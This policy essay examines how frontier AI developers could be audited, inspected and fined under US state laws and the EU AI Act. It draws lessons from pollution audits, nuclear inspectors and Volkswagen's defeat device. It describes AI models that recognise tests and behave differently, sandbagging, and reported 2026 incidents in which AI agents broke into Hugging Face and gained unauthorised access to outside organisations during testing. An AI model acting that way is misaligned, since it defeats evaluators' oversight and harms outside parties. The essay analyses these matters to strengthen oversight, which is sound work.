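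Auditors can establish whether a company followed its safety rules much more easily than whether its model is safe. Two competent auditors with the same records should agree on whether a test took place, but they may well disagree about the model's safety. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science too immature for independent evaluators to certify a system as safe, although it thinks their work encourages developers to try harder.

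Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of whether AI developers adhere to the law, according to *SB 813* (2026), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose its own conflicts of interest. The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can obtain the full report, while the public gets a summary.

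Requiring annual audits of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks would make it riskier for them to skip a promised test, but would do little about a framework that promises almost nothing. A company that says it "may consider" pausing development can pass the audit without ever pausing, and the audits could even encourage developers to make their promises vaguer. Audits of adherence therefore work best when someone other than the developer sets at least the framework's minimum content.

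### Who pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor. An auditor who reports a serious breach may lose the client, and other developers may avoid an auditor known to be strict. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and earned $52 million in fees from it in 2000, a year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

Even AI evaluators that take no money from developers depend on them for access to models. Where no law guarantees this access, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can refuse to let that evaluator see its next model.

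The best evidence on how to fix this conflict comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, a state in western India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants and placed about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

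- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose measurements were more accurate earned more.

The old system produced many false readings. Among plants that still chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7% exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as they would if auditors had picked numbers that looked plausible and legal.

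Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' skill or character. Plants' emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

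The trial tested the four changes together, so its results don't separate the effect of each. It also dealt with pollution, which auditors could measure directly. An engineer can sample the gas from a chimney again within days and compare the result with the auditor's. A second team could similarly check whether an AI developer ran a promised test or kept a log, but no instrument measures whether a model is safe. The lessons from Gujarat are therefore a more reliable guide to auditing whether developers follow rules than to judging whether their models are safe.

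Random assignment is also harder with a handful of developers and a small pool of auditors, many of whom have worked for one of the developers or hope to. Paying auditors from a central fund is easier to copy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. Auditors would no longer depend on any one developer, but the Forum's members would still be the companies under audit. A compulsory levy that a public body collects and distributes would be closer to the Gujarat system.

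For the re-checks, Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The United States has had such a body for company accounts since the Enron scandal.

### How often to inspect

Even an honest auditor can't inspect everything. The inspection game, a standard model in game theory, describes the choice between spending money on inspections and risking a breach. A firm gains *g* from an undetected breach and loses *F* if an inspector catches it. Each inspection costs *k*, and an undetected breach does *d* in harm to society, where *d* is larger than *k*. We assume for now that an inspection always finds a breach and stops it before it does harm.

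| | The authority inspects | The authority does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The firm complies | Firm: 0. Society: −*k* | Firm: 0. Society: 0 |
| The firm breaks the rule | Firm: −*F*. Society: −*k* | Firm: +*g*. Society: −*d* |

If the authority always inspected, firms would always comply and the inspections would waste money, but if it never inspected, every firm would break the rule. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the authority therefore inspects at random and firms break the rule at random, each at a rate that makes the other's two options equally good.

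Let *p* be the chance of an inspection. A firm that breaks the rule expects to gain (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*, while a firm that complies gains nothing. The two are equal when

*p* = *g* / (*g* + *F*)

Now let *q* be the chance that the firm breaks the rule. An inspection costs society *k*, and doing without one costs it *qd* on average. These are equal when

*q* = *k* / *d*

If an inspection costs 2 and an undetected breach costs 100, firms break the rule 2% of the time (2/100), whatever the fine. If a breach is worth 10 to the firm and the fine is 40, the authority inspects 20% of the time. If legislators raise the fine to 90, the authority inspects only 10% of the time, and firms still break the rule 2% of the time. A higher fine makes firms more careful at first, but the authority then saves money by inspecting less, until breaches return to their old level.

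The authority does better if it can commit in advance to an inspection rate, as the mathematician Michael Maschler showed in 1966. Suppose the fine is 40, and the authority announces that it will inspect 21% of the time and firms believe it. Breaking the rule is no longer profitable, so a firm that cares only about money always complies. Society's average loss per firm falls from 2 in the original game to 0.42, which is the cost of the inspections. A higher fine also becomes useful, because with a fine of 90 the authority could commit to inspecting just 11% of the time and reduce the cost to 0.22.

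A promise to continue inspections is difficult to keep. Once every firm complies, inspectors find no violations, and a finance ministry will be tempted to cut their budget. Firms that expect the cut will start breaking the rule again. A legislature can make the promise believable by writing the frequency of inspections into law, as Illinois did, or by paying for them from a fund that officials can't spend on anything else.

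AI fines are so low that the inspection rate would have to be very high to deter violations. For a developer that saves $50 million by skipping a test and risks a $1 million fine, the formula gives a rate of 50/51, or 98%. A lower rate might be enough if the developer also stood to lose its reputation or a contract.

Real inspectors also miss some breaches. If inspections catch only half of them, the authority in the first example must inspect 40% of the time instead of 20%. If they catch less than a fifth, even constant inspection will not deter the firm. Frequent audits with poor access can therefore deter less than rare audits with good access.

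Inspections must also lead to consequences. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the four economists who ran the audit trial, describes another experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator roughly doubled its inspections at randomly chosen plants. Average pollution barely changed. The regulator penalised only the worst offenders, and its staff were already good at finding them.

### Inspectors who stay

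Some regulators keep inspectors on site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Most sites have at least two. The inspectors watch tests and repairs, read the plant's internal problem reports and can go almost anywhere without notice. Under the NRC's rules, plant workers may not warn one another that an inspector is coming.

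A permanent inspector solves the commitment problem by being there whether or not anyone expects to find a breach. The company also has less opportunity to tidy up before an inspection. But an inspector who spends years among the same people may come to share their assumptions or interests, which economists call capture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore normally moves its resident inspectors after at most seven years.

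Resident inspectors can still miss a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor. Only a lining less than a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure cooling water. Signs had appeared for years, including rust that repeatedly clogged the plant's air filters. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the corrosion but had inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant.

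The NRC's managers had also hesitated. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant down for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's Inspector General found that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced that decision. Rotating resident inspectors does not protect against this kind of lapse, because it occurred among the managers above them.

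Large American banks have resident examiners too, with a similar record. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades in its London office while its main regulator had around 65 examiners on site. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information, but also that the regulator had not followed up reports that the bank was repeatedly breaching its risk limits. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its own supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and feared contradicting their superiors. One person he interviewed said they had seen regulatory capture set in within weeks.

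Examiners may still be useful despite these failures, since the accidents they prevent rarely make the news. A better test is what happens when examinations become less frequent. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), Kandrac and Schlusche studied an American regulator that moved a district office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of the office's supervisory staff declined to move, and examinations in the district fell sharply. The savings banks there then took more risks than similar institutions elsewhere, and more of them failed.

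Permanent inspectors see much more of a company's work than visiting auditors do, but they may get used to it and miss oddities that a newcomer could notice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses both, sending specialist teams to plants that already have resident inspectors.

### California's auditor laws and embedded evaluators

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The registry must open by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors qualified to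 judge whether a system goes well beyond the legal minimum.

Both laws regulate auditors but don't settle who must hire one. California legislators had tried to require AI audits in several earlier bills, including SB 53, but removed or lost the requirement each time. Business groups had objected that the auditing profession barely existed and had no standards. The two laws begin to address these objections. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the version of SB 813 that legislators considered in July would have a state commission set auditing standards and create procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor records.

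OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be setting its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that a commission of seven people could not know enough about every use of AI, from health care to banking. That objection is somewhat persuasive for AI in general, but less so for frontier developers, which are few and face similar risks.

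The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, a year before California must have its registry of auditors, so the auditors who set the early precedents may not have been vetted through a registry. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would block such state laws but would itself require large developers to retain a federally licensed verifier twice a year.

AB 1, a bill from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would go beyond annual audits by placing independent inspectors, called embedded evaluators, inside large developers with continuing access. The state would assign the inspectors, so a developer could not choose a lenient one. The bill counts a developer as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whereas SB 53 uses revenue. AB 1 could therefore cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

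The idea gathered support quickly. After the summer's incidents, Newsom asked a group of experts whether California should require embedded evaluators. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Mowshowitz, who supports AB 1, says it carries out the recommendations of the Newsom administration's report and in places goes further. California's Attorney General is a co-sponsor of the bill.

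An evaluator embedded at OpenAI might have changed the course of the July breach. If the evaluator had known what staff saw in late May, or had received the 27 June alert, they could have told the state without first deciding whether the event met the definition of an incident. An annual auditor would probably have learned of both warnings months later. But the embedded evaluator might also have agreed with the on-call staff that the evaluation could continue.

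The experience of nuclear plants and banks suggests how to reduce that risk. The state could rotate evaluators between companies, temporarily bar them from working for a developer they have inspected, and occasionally send a second team to repeat some of their checks. Evaluators also need someone outside the company who will act on a warning. At Davis-Besse and JPMorgan, regulators had information they failed to use.

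Pay may be a bigger problem for government inspection in AI than in other industries. An experienced AI researcher can earn far more at a frontier developer than on a government salary, so the state may struggle to recruit inspectors who understand the technology. Those it does recruit may see the companies they inspect as their next employers.

### When the test misleads

Even an honest inspector with full access can reach the wrong answer if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen exploited this weakness for years by fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software, known as a defeat device, that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel movement and the pattern of speeds. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road.

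Measurements on ordinary roads exposed the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on board. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

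Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled some cars, but California officials tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The fraud had gone undetected through thousands of official tests because every car took the same predictable laboratory test.

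A test of an AI model can mislead even if the developer is honest. During training, a model can learn to tell artificial tasks from real ones without anyone programming it to do so. A model that behaves well only when it appears to be under test will look safer than it is. A model may also hide a dangerous skill by performing below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this behaviour had become more common and had made testing before release less reliable. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act differently outside it, but evaluators can no longer assume that good results will carry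 over to ordinary use.

Making tests more realistic helps until more capable models learn to recognise those too. To find out whether a model behaves differently when tested, an auditor can compare its behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary work. The auditor would also need to confirm that the tested model is the one the company uses, a check that Brundage and colleagues include in their second level of audit.

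A developer's own monitoring can supply some of these records, but an auditor would have to test the monitoring too. In 2026, outside researchers found gaps in the system one developer used to monitor its AI agents inside the company. Records of internal use are still the easiest place for an auditor to start, because they contain fewer private customer conversations and cover models the public cannot test.

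## Fines and the agencies that impose them

Inspectors who find that a developer has broken a promise usually cannot penalise it themselves. In California, New York and Illinois, the state's Attorney General has to take the developer to court. In the EU, the European Commission can fine the developer itself. The four laws penalise similar conduct, but the largest European fine could be hundreds of times the largest American one.

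### Who can fine whom

The American penalty clauses are in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, and the European one is in the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| Law | Who acts | Breaches that can lead to a fine | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General, through a civil lawsuit | Not publishing or sending a required document; a false or misleading statement about risk or compliance; not reporting an incident; breaking the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation |
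| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Attorney General, through a civil lawsuit | The same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each subsequent one |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Attorney General, through a civil lawsuit | The same, and not having the annual audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each subsequent one |
| EU AI Act | European Commission; the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine | Breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, in each case intentionally or negligently | 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher |

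The American fines in the table apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but its penalty clause does not cover them if they fail to report.

Illinois will phase in its duties and will not require the developer's framework or the audits until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California was therefore the only one of the three states that could fine a developer in 2026 for breaking its own framework.

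New York and Illinois will also require large developers to file a statement listing their main owners and contact details. A state agency can charge $1,000 for each day the statement is missing or false. At that rate, a developer could go more than two and a half years without filing before it owed $1 million.

Legislators had considered much larger fines. In California, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). New York's original text, in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422*, allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The governor pressed for lower penalties, according to the New York Law Journal (2025), which calls the resulting stakes "modest".

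### When a fine outweighs the cost of obeying

Suppose a developer has annual turnover of $20 billion, and the rules require a test that would cost it $20 million. Leaving aside reputation, lawsuits and government contracts for now, the developer obeys if the fine multiplied by the probability of being caught is at least $20 million.

| Maximum fine | Expected fine if detection probability is 10% | Detection probability needed to deter |
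|---|---|---|
| $1 million (one violation in California) | $100,000 | Impossible |
| $3 million (one subsequent violation in New York or Illinois) | $300,000 | Impossible |
| $600 million (3% of turnover in the EU) | $60 million | 3.3% |

A single $1 million fine cannot deter this developer even if the state is certain to catch it, because paying the fine is $19 million cheaper than running the test. The European fine deters the developer once the chance of detection exceeds 3.3% ($20 million divided by $600 million).

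The European figure assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine, which it may well not do. Under the Act, the Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in its first fine under another technology law, the Digital Services Act, although that law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. If the developer in the example expected a tenth of the maximum, or $60 million, the detection probability would have to be 33%.

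A percentage fine is also weaker against a company that is growing quickly, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's turnover. If a company's turnover triples in a year, a fine of 3% of its old turnover is 1% of its new turnover. For a developer with turnover below about $670 million, the maximum European fine would be less than the $20 million cost of the test.

A fine that is too small may encourage the behaviour it is meant to deter. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which began charging parents a small fine for collecting their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have begun treating lateness as a service they could buy. Companies may respond to fines differently from parents, but the experiment is a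 reason to worry that an AI developer would treat a $1 million fine as a business expense.

### What reputation adds

Damage to a developer's reputation could make up the difference in some cases. If detection were certain, the developer in the example would obey California's law provided that exposure would cost it at least $19 million in lost business. With a 10% chance of detection, the loss would have to be at least $199 million, about 1% of its turnover.

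*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The estimated loss of reputation, measured from falls in share prices, was more than 7.5 times as large as all the legal penalties.

But companies seem to lose much less when they harm people they don't do business with. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that share prices also fell when companies broke environmental laws, but by roughly the amount of the legal penalties, so hardly any of the loss came from reputation. An investor misled by false accounts has a reason to avoid the company next time, whereas a customer who buys petrol loses nothing personally when the refinery pollutes someone else's river.

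Reputation may therefore discourage an AI developer from misleading its customers about safety more than from taking risks with the public. A bank that runs its software on a model has good reason to care whether the developer lied about the model's security, but less reason to care whether the developer skipped testing if the model could help someone make biological weapons, although most of the potential harm lies there. The severe risks that AI safety rules address resemble pollution more than false accounting, so preventing them depends more on legal penalties.

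### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety promises, made a detailed allegation under SB 53 about OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document, which OpenAI published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements, including California's. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign each risk a tier from one to three. Higher tiers call for different precautions.

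OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the documents that accompanied these releases contained no tiers. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It says the newer document explains how those practices meet particular legal requirements. On this view, OpenAI did the safety work but recorded it under the older framework.

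That defence is plausible for cyberattacks and weapons, which both frameworks address. It is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could not easily argue that this part of its promise fell outside the law. It could make that argument about manipulation, which SB 53 does not list.

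Outsiders can see only that the tiers are missing, so a prosecutor would also have to find out what happened inside the company. If OpenAI never assigned a tier for loss of control, it appears to have broken its own framework. If it assigned one but kept it private, the prosecutor would have to determine whether it met SB 53's separate duty to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model.

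The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cyber risk, and the watchdog said this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A developer that writes ambiguous rules for itself can usually find an interpretation under which it complied, and the good-faith exception for misleading statements protects it somewhat further.

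The watchdog cannot test either claim in court, because only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53. New York and Illinois have the same restriction. By early December, California had announced no fine over the missing tiers.

### How many violations is that?

SB 53 caps the fine for each violation but does not explain how to count violations. The missing tiers could count as three violations, one for each release, or as twelve, one for each of the four risks in each release. The maximum fine would be $3 million for three violations and $12 million for twelve. Under New York's scale, twelve violations could cost $34 million if "subsequent" means every violation after the first. A defendant would argue that it means a violation committed after a court has penalised an earlier one.

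The number of violations can affect the size of a fine more than the maximum penalty for each one. California's older consumer-protection laws allow a penalty of up to only $2,500 per violation, but in 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The courts had counted about 240,000 deceptive communications, such as individual brochures, at $1,250 each.

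A skipped safety test does not multiply into many violations that way, though a false statement about compliance might if a developer repeated it to thousands of customers and a court treated each repetition as a violation. SB 53 sets no daily fine for a continuing violation, so an attorney general could not be sure of collecting more from a developer that ignored its framework for a year than from one that ignored it for a week. Legislators could remove this doubt by setting a daily fine, as New York and Illinois have done for missing disclosure statements.

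California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has taken OpenAI to court over different conduct. His office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

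The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is a much older legal idea than SB 53, and American states have used it against makers of lead paint and opioids. Developers therefore can't assume that $1 million is the most a state could make them pay. But such general laws give them little notice of which precautions are enough.

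### The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The European case began with the same summer's breaches, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

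Accounts differ on when the Commission sent its requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the first reported requests on 9 September. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and the Commission did not name the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the inquiry to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) says the requests to the two companies were made in October.

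The Commission had therefore sent its first requests by 9 September, but it may not have sent them to the two companies. There may also have been two rounds, since the September requests dealt with general practices, while Stanciuc describes questions about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month or delay them until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not opened formal proceedings or accused either company of a breach.

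Any case will have to address the AI Act's exemption for research, testing or development of a model before the company places it on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and some lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption leaves the Commission no authority over such tests.

The Commission can answer by citing Article 55, which sets out the Act's main duty for the most powerful models. It requires their providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The mention of development would make little sense if the duty covered nothing a company did during that stage. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

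The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents' attack on Hugging Face does not seem to fit this definition because nobody intended it, even though breaking into another company's servers is acting in the real world in the ordinary sense. The Commission's argument from Article 55 looks stronger, especially if a model involved was later sold. No court has yet ruled on it.

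Formal requests from the AI Office change companies' incentives whatever a court decides about the exemption. Before August 2026, a developer could give the office an incomplete answer without risking a fine. An incomplete or misleading reply to a formal request is now a separate offence, with the same maximum fine of 3% of turnover, so hiding a breach during an inquiry is riskier even if the breach itself would have gone unpunished.

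### Persuasion first

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with developers, which it calls its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It reserves its formal powers for cases where those discussions are not sufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the first requests did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some.

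This approach follows a theory from *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They pictured a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, the regulator persuades and advises. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then criminal charges, and finally suspension or revocation of its licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

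A regulator rarely knows at first whether a company made an honest mistake or is testing how much it can get away with. Under responsive regulation, the company's reaction helps the regulator tell which. A developer that misread an ambiguous rule will probably comply after a conversation, while one that intended to cheat will probably stall. If the regulator punishes both immediately, it may teach the honest developer to share as little as possible and call its lawyers.

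Persuasion also saves staff time. Suppose a regulator finds ten companies in breach, and discussions with each take one month of staff time while a lawsuit takes 24. Suing all ten would take 240 months. If the regulator starts with discussions and eight companies comply, the total is 58 months: 10 for the discussions and 48 for the two remaining lawsuits.

Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works because regulators can impose penalties if it fails. A company has more reason to settle a matter through discussion if it knows the alternative is ruinous. The AI Office can escalate from discussions to compulsory questions, testing of the model, required safety measures and fines, and can ultimately restrict or recall a model. SB 53 gives California far fewer options. The Office of Emergency Services can review reports, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation,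 but the law provides little in between and no ruinous penalty.

The same book describes enforced self-regulation, an idea close to SB 53. Each company writes rules to suit its own operations, and the state enforces them. In the book's version, a regulator has to approve the rules first, and public-interest groups receive the same information as the regulator and can go to court if it fails to act. California adopted the self-written rules without either protection. With both, a state official might have questioned OpenAI's ambiguous wording before it caused a dispute, and the Midas Project could have asked a judge about the missing tiers.

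The most serious worry about using responsive regulation for AI is that escalation takes time. OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. More than four months later, the Commission had not decided whether to open a formal investigation, and OpenAI had released a new flagship model. The Commission's case against X took almost two years to go from formal proceedings to a fine, which is enough time for a developer to train and release several models.

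Regulators have been too slow even in a mature industry. An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers in March 2005. The federal workplace safety agency fined the company about $21 million that year, and BP agreed to make repairs. In 2009, the agency proposed another $87 million in fines because it found that BP had not fixed many of the hazards. By then, workers had spent four years beside equipment that the agency considered dangerous.

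Whether a regulator should try persuasion before penalties depends on what could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose a developer runs agents in a leaky test environment, with a 1% chance each month of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. Three months of discussions would then add about $300 million in expected damage, far more than any lawsuit would cost. If the developer instead ran the underlying test but left a risk tier out of a document, the same delay would do almost no harm. Regulators can start with persuasion for paperwork and disputed wording, and with severe sanctions when a model might escape or help someone make a weapon. For those severe cases, they need the power to block a model as well as to fine its developer.

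Relying on persuasion also increases the risk that a regulator will come to favor the companies it oversees. The AI Office spent a year in technical discussions with developers before it gained its enforcement powers. Its staff learned things they could not easily have learned otherwise, but a company that handles such discussions well may get less scrutiny than it deserves. If the office published its reasons for sending formal requests to some developers and not others, outsiders could judge whether this had happened.

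Companies sometimes change their position on regulation without being fined. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). But OpenAI made the request after a breach had embarrassed it and while legislators were already considering stricter rules, so this is weak evidence that persuasion alone works.

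### Evidence that enforcement changes conduct

The best evidence comes from workplace safety in California, where the state agency used to select some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Because inspections were assigned at random, later differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect how dangerous the workplaces were to begin with.

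Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or made firms more likely to close. This is relevant to AI policy because developers often object that enforcement will damage their industry. However, the finding may not carry over to AI, since a month's delay may cost a frontier developer far more than a new guard rail costs a factory.

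The study measured the overall effect of a visit, so it could not separate the effect of fines from that of the inspector's advice or the attention managers pay to safety after a visit. It probably also missed part of the benefit of enforcement, because workplaces in the comparison group knew they might be inspected next. In the Gujarat inspection experiment, by contrast, extra visits barely reduced pollution, perhaps because most plants had no penalty to fear.

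*What Works?*, a meta-analysis by Schell-Busey, Simpson, Rorie and Alper (2016), covers a wider range of misconduct. It statistically combines the results of 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime, sorting the attempts into types such as new laws, punishments and regulatory measures like inspections. Punishment alone had no consistent effect. Combinations of measures, such as regular inspections together with education and the threat of penalties, reduced offending most clearly.

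The finding supports the mixture that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, but it does not establish that escalating in their order works better than applying several methods at once. The 58 studies covered very different offences and used different measures. Some asked managers how they would behave in an imaginary situation, which may be a poor guide to what they would do when facing a real deadline with a bonus at stake. Punishment may look ineffective partly because most of the fines that researchers can study are small, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about the effect of a $600 million fine.

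Neither study can show how much enforcement would reduce the likelihood of a rare catastrophe. To detect a 9.4% fall reliably, researchers would need roughly 1,600 accidents in each of the two groups they compare. The California researchers had plenty of injuries to count because thousands of workers are hurt every year. If an AI catastrophe happened once a decade, there would be too few to run such a study.

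Researchers can instead count smaller failures, such as skipped tests, late incident reports and agents that reach the internet without permission. But a drop in small failures does not guarantee a drop in large ones. Before the Texas City explosion, BP took its falling personal injury rate as a sign that its refineries were safe, according to the independent panel that later reviewed them. Slips and falls had become rarer while the equipment that contained flammable liquids deteriorated. An AI regulator that rewarded developers for filing reports on time could make the same mistake. It would do better to count failures that could lead to a disaster, such as staff dismissing a monitoring alert.

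### The agencies' staff and expertise

The agency needs staff who can understand what the alert meant. The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission has also recruited 60 independent experts to a Scientific Panel that can alert the Office to systemic risks. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October.

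The safety unit's forty specialists may be enough to question a handful of frontier developers, but they will struggle to investigate two at once while also testing models and defending a fine in court. Each company can put more engineers and lawyers on a single case than the unit employs. With so few people, the Office can't reconstruct every event itself, which makes the developers' duty to answer its questions truthfully especially valuable.

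New York has gone further than California in building a dedicated agency. Under the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, large developers will pay the running costs of the RAISE Act's office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois will also charge developers for administering its law. Such fees help protect an agency from budget cuts.

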